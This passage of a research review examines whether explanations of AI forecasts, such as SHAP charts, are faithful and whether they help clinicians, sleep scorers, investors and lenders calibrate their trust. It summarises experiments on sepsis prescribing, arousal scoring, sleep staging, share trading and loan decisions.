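The argument is weak partly because sensible reasons are easy to produce. Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict sepsis up to six hours ahead from 40 inputs, including eight vital signs and 26 laboratory results. An explanation that picked its top input at random would name a vital sign or laboratory result 85% of the time, and a doctor could find a reason for most of them.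 Their best network had a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.45, so about two in three of its alarms were false. A chart with lactate at the top would look as reassuring for a false alarm as for a correct one.

Even a faithful score for lactate does not show what the network learned about it. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues filled in missing values with the median, as many researchers do. A network could learn that any value other than the exact median means that someone was worried enough to order the test. It would then be detecting the staff's suspicion of sepsis, but the explanation would still attribute the prediction to lactate. A researcher could test for this by giving the network the same record twice, once with a normal measured value and once with the median, and comparing the predictions.

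It is also a mistake to reject an explanation because it looks odd. In Brankovic and colleagues' ward data, the number of recorded vital signs was among the five most important inputs for both the network and the trees. This number has no direct physiological meaning, but nurses take more measurements when a patient worries them. If its high importance score is faithful, it is more useful than a high score for blood pressure, because it indicates that the model's predictions partly reflect what staff already suspect and may be less accurate on a ward with different measurement habits.

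Brankovic and colleagues compared each explanation with the vital sign that later set off the alert. The top-ranked input matched that vital sign in 48% of cases for SHAP on the trees, 69% for SHAP on the network and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition. When they excluded cases where an administrative input such as length of stay ranked first, the figures rose to between 75% and 80%. This check is stricter than asking a doctor, but it does not measure faithfulness. If a network predicts an oxygen alert from a fast heart rate, a faithful explanation will rank heart rate first and be counted as a miss.

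Medical knowledge is more useful for finding faults in a model than for ruling them out. If an explanation passes a deletion test and attributes most of the forecast to the bed number, something is wrong with the model. Attributing the forecast to lactate is medically plausible, but researchers still need to check that the model works on new patients.

### Explanations of market forecasts

Faithful explanations can mislead investors in a way that has no close parallel in hospital care, because forecasts of returns contain so little information. If returns and forecasts follow bell curves, forecasts that get the direction right 51% of the time account for about 0.1% of the variation in returns. Suppose a model predicts a rise of 0.05% and the share then gains 2%. A chart can correctly divide the 0.05% among interest rates, volume and past returns, but it explains almost nothing about why the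 share rose.

Small forecasts also make some tests too easy to pass. Ozyegen and colleagues' 10% threshold would be 0.005 percentage points here, and replacing nearly any input could move the forecast that far. A fund should set the threshold in percentage points of return, or rely on the comparison with random removal.

Forecasts of price levels avoid tiny numbers, but their explanations can suggest skill that the model lacks. *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude, 2024) describes a study by Freeborough and van Zyl of recurrent networks that predict share prices. Recent days mattered most, the various daily prices mattered about equally, and trading volume mattered little. A model that only repeated the latest price would show a similar pattern, so the pattern is not evidence of skill. Importance scores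 from deleting and shuffling inputs were fairly consistent across the study's three types of network, while those from integrated gradients and added noise varied a lot.

Explanations can also fail to show a change of regime, such as the start of a financial crisis. Suppose a network has learned that returns fall by 0.5% for each percentage point that interest rates rise. A rise of 0.2 points then contributes −0.1% to its forecast. If the true relationship reverses, the contribution is still −0.1%. The explanation remains faithful to the network, but the forecast is now wrong, and only the forecast errors show the change. García-García and colleagues suggest monitoring explanations over time for signs of structural change. This can reveal that the inputs have become unusual or that a retrained network has learned something new, but it would miss this reversal.

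The baseline can also go out of date. If the average volatility in the training data is 1% and a crisis raises it to 4%, volatility will have a large score on almost every day of the crisis. The chart then shows that the market is unusual, which the investor already knows, but doesn't show why Tuesday's forecast differs from Monday's.

Two surveys interpret the same result differently. Nakagawa and colleagues explained a network for share returns with layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that passes the forecast back through the layers. The explanation gave a large role to the "value" factor (how cheap a share is relative to the company's accounts), whereas simple correlations gave it a small one. García-García and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the network had found non-linear effects that depend on the regime. Arsenault and colleagues conclude that the difference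 neither confirms nor refutes the method, which needs more rigorous testing in finance. Their interpretation is safer, since an error in the explanation would produce the same disagreement.

### How often researchers test their explanations

The surveys suggest that forecasting papers seldom test their explanations. Arsenault and colleagues reviewed financial forecasting papers from 2018 to June 2023 and found no standard way to measure whether an explanation is reliable. *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (2025) reviewed 50 studies of electricity load, prices and renewable generation. SHAP or a variant appeared in 62% of them, but the review calls the lack of rigorous robustness testing a critical gap. In medicine, Taparugssanagorn and colleagues write that researchers often judge the clinical relevance of explanations only qualitatively. A good result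 for SHAP on one network does not carry over to another, so readers should assume that nobody has checked a paper's SHAP chart unless the paper reports a test on its own forecaster.

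## Experiments with clinicians

Even a faithful explanation is useful on a ward only if it helps clinicians make better decisions. To test this, an experiment must compare AI support with and without explanations, and include some wrong advice. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed models that predict problems around surgery in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. They found no standard framework for evaluating the explanations, and little use of the models at the bedside.

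The experiments closest to bedside forecasting used simpler models than deep networks. Two others used deep networks, but the technicians in them scored sleep recordings, which involves classifying past events rather than forecasting. All of these experiments therefore provide indirect evidence about deep forecasters.

### Low oxygen during anaesthesia

The review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* covers Prescience, a system that predicts the risk of low blood oxygen during general anaesthesia and shows which factors raise or lower it. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*. They trained boosted decision trees on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. Five anaesthetists then estimated the risk from replayed records and did better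 with the system than without it. The researchers calculated that anaesthetists who now anticipate 15% of low-oxygen events could anticipate 30% with the system.

This result does not show that the explanations helped, because the anaesthetists saw either the record alone or the record with both the predicted risk and its explanation. The predicted risk alone could have produced the whole gain. Overall accuracy also does not measure how often they followed wrong predictions.

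Warnings can have a large effect without explanations. The same review describes a randomised trial of a system that warned anaesthetists of low blood pressure during surgery but did not break its forecasts down by input. Patients whose anaesthetists received the warnings had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. Staff in the trial also followed a treatment protocol, so the warnings may not account for the whole difference.

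### Prescribing for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they often disagree about the doses. The AI Clinician is a system that recommends doses of both. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, divided into four-hour blocks. It sorts each patient into one of 750 groups, called states, and recommends the treatment that it estimates will give patients in that state the best chance of survival. It works from measurements that change over time, but it is not a deep network, and it recommends treatments rather than forecasting measurements.

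Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the system with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour in 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's record. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. The table shows how much their prescriptions differed from those based on the record alone.

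| Added information | Fluid (ml/h) | p | Vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI only | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI changed prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not change them further. The measure counts a difference of 50 ml/h in either direction as 50, so it would be above zero even for two groups of doctors who had seen the same information. It does not measure how far the doctors moved towards the AI's doses.

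Consultants rated the explanations' usefulness at 1.97 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and more junior doctors rated it at 2.22. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on clinicians' own reports to judge whether explanations work.

The explanation was weak. It listed the five measurements closest to the average for the patient's state, so a temperature that exactly matched the average would come first even if it had no bearing on the dose. The list showed why the patient was typical of the state, but not why the system recommended a particular treatment. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. A better explanation might have had more effect, or the doctors may already have been following the AI as much as they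 were willing to.

Nobody knew the right dose for these patients, and the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice. The experiment measured influence but could not show whether explanations helped doctors follow good recommendations and reject bad ones.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

A later experiment did include bad recommendations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses in a simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. For each of six sepsis cases, the doctors examined the patient and chose doses, then saw a recommendation on a large screen and confirmed or changed their choice. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme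 overdoses or underdoses.

Four explanations appeared around every recommendation:

- a description of how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality
- the five most important inputs
- the three most influential examples from the training data

If doctors use explanations to catch errors, they should look at the explanations more when the advice is unsafe. The doctors looked at the AI screen more for unsafe advice, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice, but most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose by a quarter, from 75 to 94. This increase was not statistically significant, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

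They measured the AI's influence on each prescription as

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose).

A doctor who starts at 100 ml/h, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has a score of 50/200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. Neither the number of fixations nor the blink rate, another sign of attention, clearly predicted this score.

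The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 mcg/kg/min and from safe ones by 0.04, partly because the unsafe recommendations were so extreme. Their final fluid doses differed about equally from unsafe (155 ml/h) and safe (171 ml/h) recommendations.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether explanations can protect doctors from a faulty model, because it had no AI-only condition and each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. If a real system recommended a dangerous dose, its explanation might reveal the mistake, for example by giving high importance to an impossible reading. The explanations in this experiment could not reveal a mistake in this way.

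Nagendran and colleagues cite two other experiments. In one, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations about antidepressants. In the other, whose participants were not clinicians, AI advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. The participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was good.

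### Accepting part of a recommendation

A doctor who receives advice about two drugs can follow the advice on only one. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients from a hospital database. The researchers used a version of the AI Clinician that they had retrained on newer records, and chose cases in which its advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

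For each patient, the participants decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain the doses of fluid and vasopressor. They had no AI for the first patient and only a written recommendation for the second. For the third patient, the recommendation came with a SHAP chart of five measurements, and for the fourth, it came with a chart comparing five possible treatments. The conditions always came in this order, so any improvement in ratings could also reflect growing familiarity with the system.

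Adding the SHAP chart to the written recommendation raised clinicians' rating of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and their rating of how much the AI had added to their confidence by 1.08 points. Their decisions hardly changed. They chose exactly the AI's treatment about 42% of the time in every condition with AI, and their choices matched it 33% of the time without AI. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference is about ten matches versus eight, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

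The AI did seem to affect decisions in a less direct way. Without it, 63% of decisions matched the choice that most of the senior doctors made, compared with 50% with it. But of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the AI's. The transcripts help to explain this. Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns of behaviour:

- Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, though it made some of them more confident and others less so.
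- Twelve negotiated with it. They might accept the vasopressor but add fluid, adjust a dose, or wait an hour or two before starting the second treatment.
- Three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and tended to accept when they were unsure.
- Two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

Half of these clinicians neither simply followed nor simply rejected the advice, so a study that recorded only those two responses would miss what they did. Clinicians often rejected advice for practical reasons. One said that a recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". Eleven said they would want more bedside information that the AI did not have, such as an ultrasound scan.

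The explanations sometimes led clinicians to reject advice. One could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood should lead to fluids rather than a vasopressor, and decided against the recommendation. The researchers had made the chart by training a separate model to predict whether a patient belonged to a given state, then applying SHAP to that model. As in the 2023 prescribing experiment, the explanation was meant to address the patient's state, while the clinicians wanted to know the reason for the treatment, so even perfectly accurate SHAP scores could have misled them.

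This study also had no known right answers, so it cannot show whether the clinicians who ignored the AI were right to distrust it or missed a chance to improve their treatment.

### Scoring arousals during sleep

The clearest comparison of trust and accuracy with a deep time series network comes from sleep medicine. An arousal is a brief disturbance of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity, and technicians count arousals to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested a convolutional network with eight professional scorers in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. The network uses dozens of signals from a night's recording to mark where arousals probably begin.

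The scorers worked with the AI in four ways. They saw its suggestions either from the start or only after scoring the recording themselves, as a check, and either with or without explanations. The explanations used DeepLIFT, which compares activity inside the network with its activity for a reference input, to highlight influential stretches of the ten most important signals. Scorers could also see the network's confidence over time and the threshold for marking an arousal, so any benefit could have come from the confidence display rather than the highlighting.

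On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.3 for the AI without explanations and 8.8 for the AI with them. Usefulness ratings rose from 7.4 to 9.0. All eight scorers said the explanations were completely understandable and helped them check the suggestions.

Accuracy is harder to assess because experts disagree about arousals. When the participants and the original hospital scorers marked the same two recordings, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of about 0.11). Kraft and colleagues therefore measured accuracy against both a consensus of all these scorers and the original hospital scores, which came from the same data set as the network's training labels.

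The AI gave no overall benefit when the scorers' marks were compared with the consensus. The average F1 score was 0.57 both before and after the scorers saw the suggestions. Average misses fell from 23 to 12, but false marks rose from 61 to 90. The researchers conclude that, on average, the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. These figures combine a recording with explanations and one without. The comparison also slightly favours unaided scoring, because the participants' own unaided marks helped form the consensus.

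The average rose from 0.42 to 0.56 when measured against the hospital scores. The AI had moved people towards the scoring style it had learned, which is an improvement only if that style is correct.

The paper's abstract reports that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI as a check. The next table shows where this figure comes from. All the scores use the hospital standard.

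| When scorers used the AI | Explanation | AI alone (F1) | Scorers with AI (F1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | No | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| As a check | No | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| As a check | Yes | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

The 30% increase is in the ratio, which rose from 0.69 to 0.90. The scorers' F1 score rose by only about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. When they used the AI from the start, their score was lower with explanations, but the ratio was higher because the AI had done worse on that recording. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that a high ratio indicates how closely people followed the AI and does not guarantee greater accuracy.

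Each condition also used a different patient's recording, the same one for all eight scorers, so a difference between conditions could come from the patient rather than the explanation. This makes the gain in accuracy uncertain, while the rise in reported trust is large. Explanations also increased the median scoring time from 18 to 36 minutes when scorers had the AI from the start, and from 38 to 66 minutes when they used it as a check.

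One participant said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. After using it as a check, the participant had 311 marks on the two recordings, only 75 of which matched the consensus. Kraft and colleagues describe this as a strong indication of "misplaced trust". In a later session, the same participant looked only at the moments the AI had flagged and finished in five minutes. That session had no explanations, so explanations cannot be the whole cause of the over-reliance. The AI happened to do well on that recording, and the shortcut gave the best arousal count of any participant in that condition.

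Scorers rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility, but this does not show that the explanations were faithful. DeepLIFT ranked breathing movements and pulse as the network's most important signals, whereas the scoring rules require an arousal to be visible in brain activity. Either the network had learned to use indirect signs or the attributions were wrong. The researchers had used random noise as the reference input and warned that this might distort DeepLIFT's scores for some signals. They suggested that any unfaithful explanations would let them see whether the participants noticed.

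### Catching the network's mistakes in sleep staging

An earlier study, *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), reported how people handled wrong predictions with and without explanations. It used a convolutional network that assigns each 30-second stretch of brain activity to one of five stages of sleep or wakefulness. Nine technicians scored the same recordings twice, once with only the network's predictions and once with explanations as well, with a break in between to reduce the effect of memory.

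In the explanations, boxes marked the patterns that technicians look for, and highlighting showed the stretches that most influenced the network. The average score for staging, a version of F1 averaged over the stages, was 60.22 without explanations and 61.31 with them (p = 0.09). For the four technicians with less than five years of experience, it rose from 56.75 to 60.59 (p = 0.05). The paper's discussion gives p values of 0.17 and 0.02 for what seem to be the same comparisons, so the evidence for a benefit to novices is weak.

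On another part of the data, the technicians scored 43.23 without any AI and 68.04 with the explained AI. The AI-only comparison suggests that nearly all of this gain came from the predictions. If Hwang and colleagues had compared only the explained AI with no AI, as the Prescience study did, the explanations might have seemed to add about 25 points.

The network was wrong about 121 of the 392 stretches in the test. Technicians detected about 28.5% of its errors whether or not they had explanations. They corrected a wrong stage in 15.7% of cases without explanations and 16.4% with them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations made the predictions more convincing but did not reveal which ones were doubtful.

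The design of the display may be partly to blame. A technician who helped develop it found too many patterns confusing, so the final version showed only those relevant to the predicted stage. If the network wrongly predicted the second stage of sleep, the screen would show whatever evidence the network had found for that stage and leave out the evidence for others. This made the display easier to read, but a technician looking for an error also needs the evidence against the prediction.

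Seven of the nine technicians said the system helped them review predictions. One had noticed that the network mistook sweat artefacts for the slow waves of deep sleep, and so checked its deep-sleep predictions more carefully. This is an example of calibrated trust, but the average results show that it was too rare to improve error detection.

### Biased models and medical images

Much larger experiments have used images, so they are indirect evidence about time series. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Half saw AI predictions alone, and the others also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model. Some predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, predict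 pneumonia because the patient was old.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost, but the confidence interval for this effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may help even less with time series, because a doubtful score for one blood-pressure reading among thousands should be harder to notice than a heat map over the wrong part of an X-ray.

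In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tested a system that explains its diagnosis in dermatologists' terms and marks the relevant parts of the lesion. Clinicians trusted it more than the same kind of support without explanations, and felt more confident in their own diagnoses. Their diagnostic accuracy did not clearly improve over AI-only support. Their trust also did not track the model's confidence, whereas well-calibrated users would have trusted the system less when its confidence was low.

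### SHAP plots and clinical language

Clinicians may find a SHAP plot hard to use because it gives numbers without medical reasons. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three displays with 63 surgeons and physicians. Participants made a decision, saw the system's advice and could then revise their answer. The advice's influence on their answers, measured with the same formula as in the eye-tracking study, averaged 0.50 for the advice alone, 0.61 with a SHAP plot, and 0.73 with a SHAP plot and a written clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings rose in the same order.

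Clinical language clearly made the advice more persuasive, but whether that helps depends on the advice. Suppose a doctor plans to give 2 units of blood and the system recommends 4. An influence of 0.50 moves the doctor to 3 units, and an influence of 0.73 to about 3.5. The higher influence improves the decision if 4 is right and worsens it if 2 is right. An average influence score cannot distinguish these cases, so the experiment does not show that written explanations improved calibration.

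The format of an explanation can also affect accuracy. In a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues, cited by Kraft and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate and more open to the AI's advice when explanations pointed to features of the image than when they were based on typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of the explanations' influence, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires.

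### What these designs can show about calibrated trust

The sleep-staging and chest X-ray experiments come closest to testing calibrated trust, because both included AI support without explanations and reported results for wrong predictions separately. Neither found that explanations clearly helped people to resist those predictions. The sepsis experiments can show that an explanation changed opinions more than prescriptions, but because the right answers were unknown, they cannot show whether the clinicians should have changed their prescriptions.

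Small samples make it especially hard to measure how clinicians respond to wrong advice, since most advice in a realistic study has to be good. If clinicians followed 50% of wrong forecasts without explanations and 40% with them, an experiment would need about 385 decisions on wrong forecasts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each clinician made several of these decisions. The eye-tracking study had at most 38 decisions on unsafe advice.

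These designs also reveal little about how trust changes from moment to moment. The arousal study, for example, measured trust with a questionnaire at the end, which gives a single score for each type of AI. To test whether an explanation helps when a forecaster suddenly becomes unreliable, researchers could replay recorded operations to anaesthetists, showing the forecast with or without its explanation. After each new forecast, they could ask the anaesthetists whether they would act on it. The outcomes are already in the records, so the researchers could check whether reliance falls after the forecaster begins to fail, and after how many minutes.

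## Experiments with investors, lenders and forecast users

An investor who doubts a share forecast has much less to check it against than an anaesthetist who doubts a blood-pressure forecast. The anaesthetist can look at the patient, but the share price depends largely on future news. All the experiments below are indirect evidence about explanations of deep forecasters. Two of them attached explanations to time-series forecasts, but neither used a deep network. The others involved loans, property prices, a simple business game or forecasts without explanations.

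### Buying and selling shares

In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) asked 184 people with little or no trading experience to make four decisions, each about a different company. In two decisions, participants could invest an imaginary $100 in a share, and in the other two, they already owned $100 of the share and could sell it. They saw a price chart with technical indicators (summaries of recent trading that some investors use to predict prices), a prediction of whether the price would be higher or lower in seven days, and the model's confidence. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and its five inputs included volatility and an index of news sentiment. Participants earned £0.50 for each correct decision.

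Each participant made one decision without an explanation and one with each of the following:

- the three most similar past days, with their indicators and the model's predictions for them
- a table of the current indicators, coloured by their SHAP scores
- a rule extracted from the forest, with a threshold for each indicator

The researchers chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong at both high confidence (75% to 90%) and low confidence (12% to 55%). The displayed confidence therefore did not indicate whether a prediction was right, and anyone who always followed the model would have been right about half the time.

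The table shows how people responded. Cau and colleagues report a third of these figures, and the rest follow from their regression coefficients.

| Model's confidence | Explanation | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 52% | 46% | 37% |
| Low | Similar days | 49% | 46% | 48% |
| Low | SHAP colours | 39% | 33% | 52% |
| Low | Rule | 41% | 39% | 55% |
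| High | None | 38% | 39% | 63% |
| High | Similar days | 43% | 39% | 53% |
| High | SHAP colours | 53% | 46% | 41% |
| High | Rule | 51% | 55% | 54% |

People who saw SHAP colours or a rule made more correct decisions than those without an explanation when the model was confident, but fewer when it was not. Cau and colleagues conclude that an interface should explain only confident predictions, and that SHAP colours and rules can produce appropriate trust in a confident model.

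The evidence for this is weak. Averaged over the two confidence levels, people decided correctly about 45% or 46% of the time in every condition, so the explanations did not help overall. The benefit at high confidence also depends on a strange result in the condition without explanations, where people followed 63% of the wrong predictions and only 39% of the right ones. Each of those percentages comes from roughly 45 decisions, so chance may account for part of the difference.

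As the researchers had expected, SHAP colours did better than similar days at high confidence, by 52.5% to 43.0%. But with about 90 decisions in each condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Their regression compared each kind of explanation with no explanation, so it did not test this difference directly.

The results also do not show that people could tell correct advice from incorrect advice. With SHAP colours and a confident model, they followed 46% of correct predictions and 41% of incorrect ones. With a rule, they followed 55% of correct predictions and 54% of incorrect ones.

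It may be unreasonable to expect any explanation to do much better here. A prediction counted as wrong if the price moved the other way in the next seven days, which can happen because of news that no model could have foreseen. A faithful explanation looks the same whether the prediction turns out lucky or unlucky. An explanation can help people reject a forecast only if it reveals a fault they recognise.

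A better experiment would plant such faults. For example, when a company splits each of its shares into two, the share price halves but the owner loses nothing. If nobody corrects the data, a forecasting model will treat the split as a 50% crash, and a faithful chart will show that this drop dominates the forecast. An investor who knew about the split could then reject the forecast for a good reason.

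The model was also unusually accurate, at about 71% on test data, compared with about 51% for good models of daily returns. Cau and colleagues picked the four companies out of about 500 for which their method worked best, so some of that accuracy is probably luck. They also smoothed the data first, which removes some of the randomness that real investors face.

Participants ranked the explanation below both the chart and the prediction in helping them decide. Cau and colleagues call this ranking "reliance", but it records what participants believed had influenced them rather than what they did.

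### Forecasting a company's sales

Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, explained forecasts of how many sales deals a Finnish consultancy would close in a month. The inputs were counts of meetings and similar activities from that month and the previous three. Ten years of monthly data was too little to train a deep network, so the researchers used support vector regression, an older method for fitting curves. Its forecasts were off by 9.3% on average.

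In a study by Saluja and colleagues, 60 people, mostly from a university, each looked at ten forecasts. Twenty saw LIME explanations, 20 saw SHAP explanations, and 20 saw only the inputs and the forecast. Out of 200 answers per group, the LIME group answered yes 86 times, the SHAP group 82 times, and the group without explanations seven times. Saluja and colleagues conclude that the explanations greatly helped people understand the predictions.

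However, the groups answered different questions. The LIME and SHAP groups were asked whether the explanation had helped them understand the prediction better, while the third group was asked whether they could understand the prediction. The first question is easier to answer "yes" to, because an explanation can help someone who still finds the forecast puzzling. Even so, both the LIME and SHAP groups answered "no" more often than "yes".

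The answers also measure only whether people felt they understood. For December 2018, the LIME explanation ranked first the hours that sales staff had spent in meetings, with a strong negative effect. The SHAP explanation of the same forecast ranked first the previous month's meetings about top clients, and all five of its top inputs raised the forecast. The two lists shared three inputs. People found LIME and SHAP helpful about equally often, even though the methods could explain the same model so differently.

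Saluja and colleagues considered asking people to predict the model's output, but thought it unreasonable to expect them to give a number. Aksu and colleagues later avoided this problem by having people draw the forecast.

The answers about trust are similarly hard to compare. In the group without explanations, 95% expected that explanations would make the predictions more trustworthy or satisfying. Among those who received explanations, 55% of the LIME group and 32% of the SHAP group said the explanations were good enough for them to trust the predictions. Participants were not asked to act on a forecast, so the study provides no evidence about reliance.

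### Reasons attached to advice

A few words about where advice comes from can affect whether people take it. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), 449 people in the United States ran an imaginary lemonade stand for two weeks. Each day they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then chose how many cups to make. From the third day they also received advice, which they could accept or ignore. They were paid two cents for each game coin of profit.

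Every group received the same advice, but its description varied. The first group learned only that an algorithm recommended a certain number of cups, such as six. The second also learned that the recommendation used several years of data from lemonade stands. The third read that it used those data together with their own past sales and market demand, and the fourth read that it used the data from other stands and had "90 percent certainty". The fifth received the advice from a supposed human expert.

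On the first day of advice, 73% of the group that saw the certainty figure accepted it, compared with an average of 57% for the other algorithm groups. The advice then matched demand exactly for several days, and by day 7 about 86% of all participants accepted it. That day the algorithm recommended ten cups, but nobody bought any.

The next day, acceptance fell by 41% in the group given no reason, 21% in the group that saw the certainty figure and 16% in the group that read about their own sales. By day 10, the differences between the algorithm groups had mostly disappeared.

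Ben David and colleagues present the smaller falls as an advantage of explanations. They were an advantage in this game because the advice became accurate again, but if the algorithm had stayed broken, they would have shown over-reliance. The certainty figure could not help anyone decide which advice to doubt, because it was 90% every day, including the day of the failure.

People also offered to pay more for advice that came with a reason. Groups given reasons offered an average of 1.8 coins, while the group given the algorithm's advice without a reason offered 1.0, although the advice was identical. A company selling forecasts would therefore have a motive to add explanations whether or not they improve decisions.

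### Explanations that change what people believe

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found that explanations can make decisions worse. They gave each of 607 laypeople ten units of money at a time to keep or invest with a borrower. Investors received 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay. Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, including scores for traits such as patience and competitiveness.

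Everyone first made ten decisions alone, then 20 with a model's predictions, then the original ten again without the model. Half the participants saw only the predictions, while the others also saw LIME scores for the ten facts. The table shows the percentage of decisions that maximised the investor's income.

| Stage | Predictions only | Predictions and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.3% | 60.7% |
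| With the model | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Alone again | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The loss came mainly from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. The LIME charts showed competitiveness as a strong reason to expect no repayment, which participants already tended to believe. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, participants who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who didn't. The group with explanations made the right decision about these borrowers 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the other group.

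Investors could make this error by counting an attribution score twice. Suppose a model would give a borrower a 70% chance of repaying, but high competitiveness lowers this by 15 points, to 55%. Investing pays on average if the chance is above 50%, so the investor should go ahead. An investor who sees the −15 beside the prediction and subtracts it again gets 40% and refuses. A reader could make the same mistake with a SHAP chart beside a blood-pressure forecast, because the forecast already includes every contribution on the chart.

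After the model was removed, participants who had seen LIME scores still gave more weight to competitiveness and patience than they had before seeing the scores. The scores had also shown that agreeableness, the trait participants had relied on most, hardly mattered. Participants gave it less weight while they could see the scores, but went back to their old weighting afterwards.

In a second experiment, 153 experts from the German property industry estimated listing prices for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. Before and after the main task, they stated how much the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to the price per square metre. Experts who saw a model's predictions changed these figures by an average of €165, about as much as experts who had no help. Those who also saw SHAP values changed their figures by an average of €299, generally towards the SHAP values. Experts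 who had been confident in their original belief shifted more when the SHAP value pointed in the direction they had expected.

Bauer and colleagues found that the experts also applied their new beliefs to a related task, pricing a flat in Chemnitz, which has a very different housing market. The experts seem to have treated SHAP values partly as facts about the market, although the values describe only the model.

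### Choosing not to see an explanation

Most experiments show participants the explanation automatically, but when people can choose whether to see it, many don't look. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants who were not working loan officers played that role. They decided about real $10,000 loans from a private US lender with the help of a model's predictions of default risk. Recruiting News Network's *Employees aren't questioning AI advice enough* reports 2,512 participants.

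According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one. Some participants received a fixed bonus, while others received a bonus only if the loan was repaid. The second group was more eager to see predictions but more likely to avoid explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, the difference in avoidance was about 10 percentage points.

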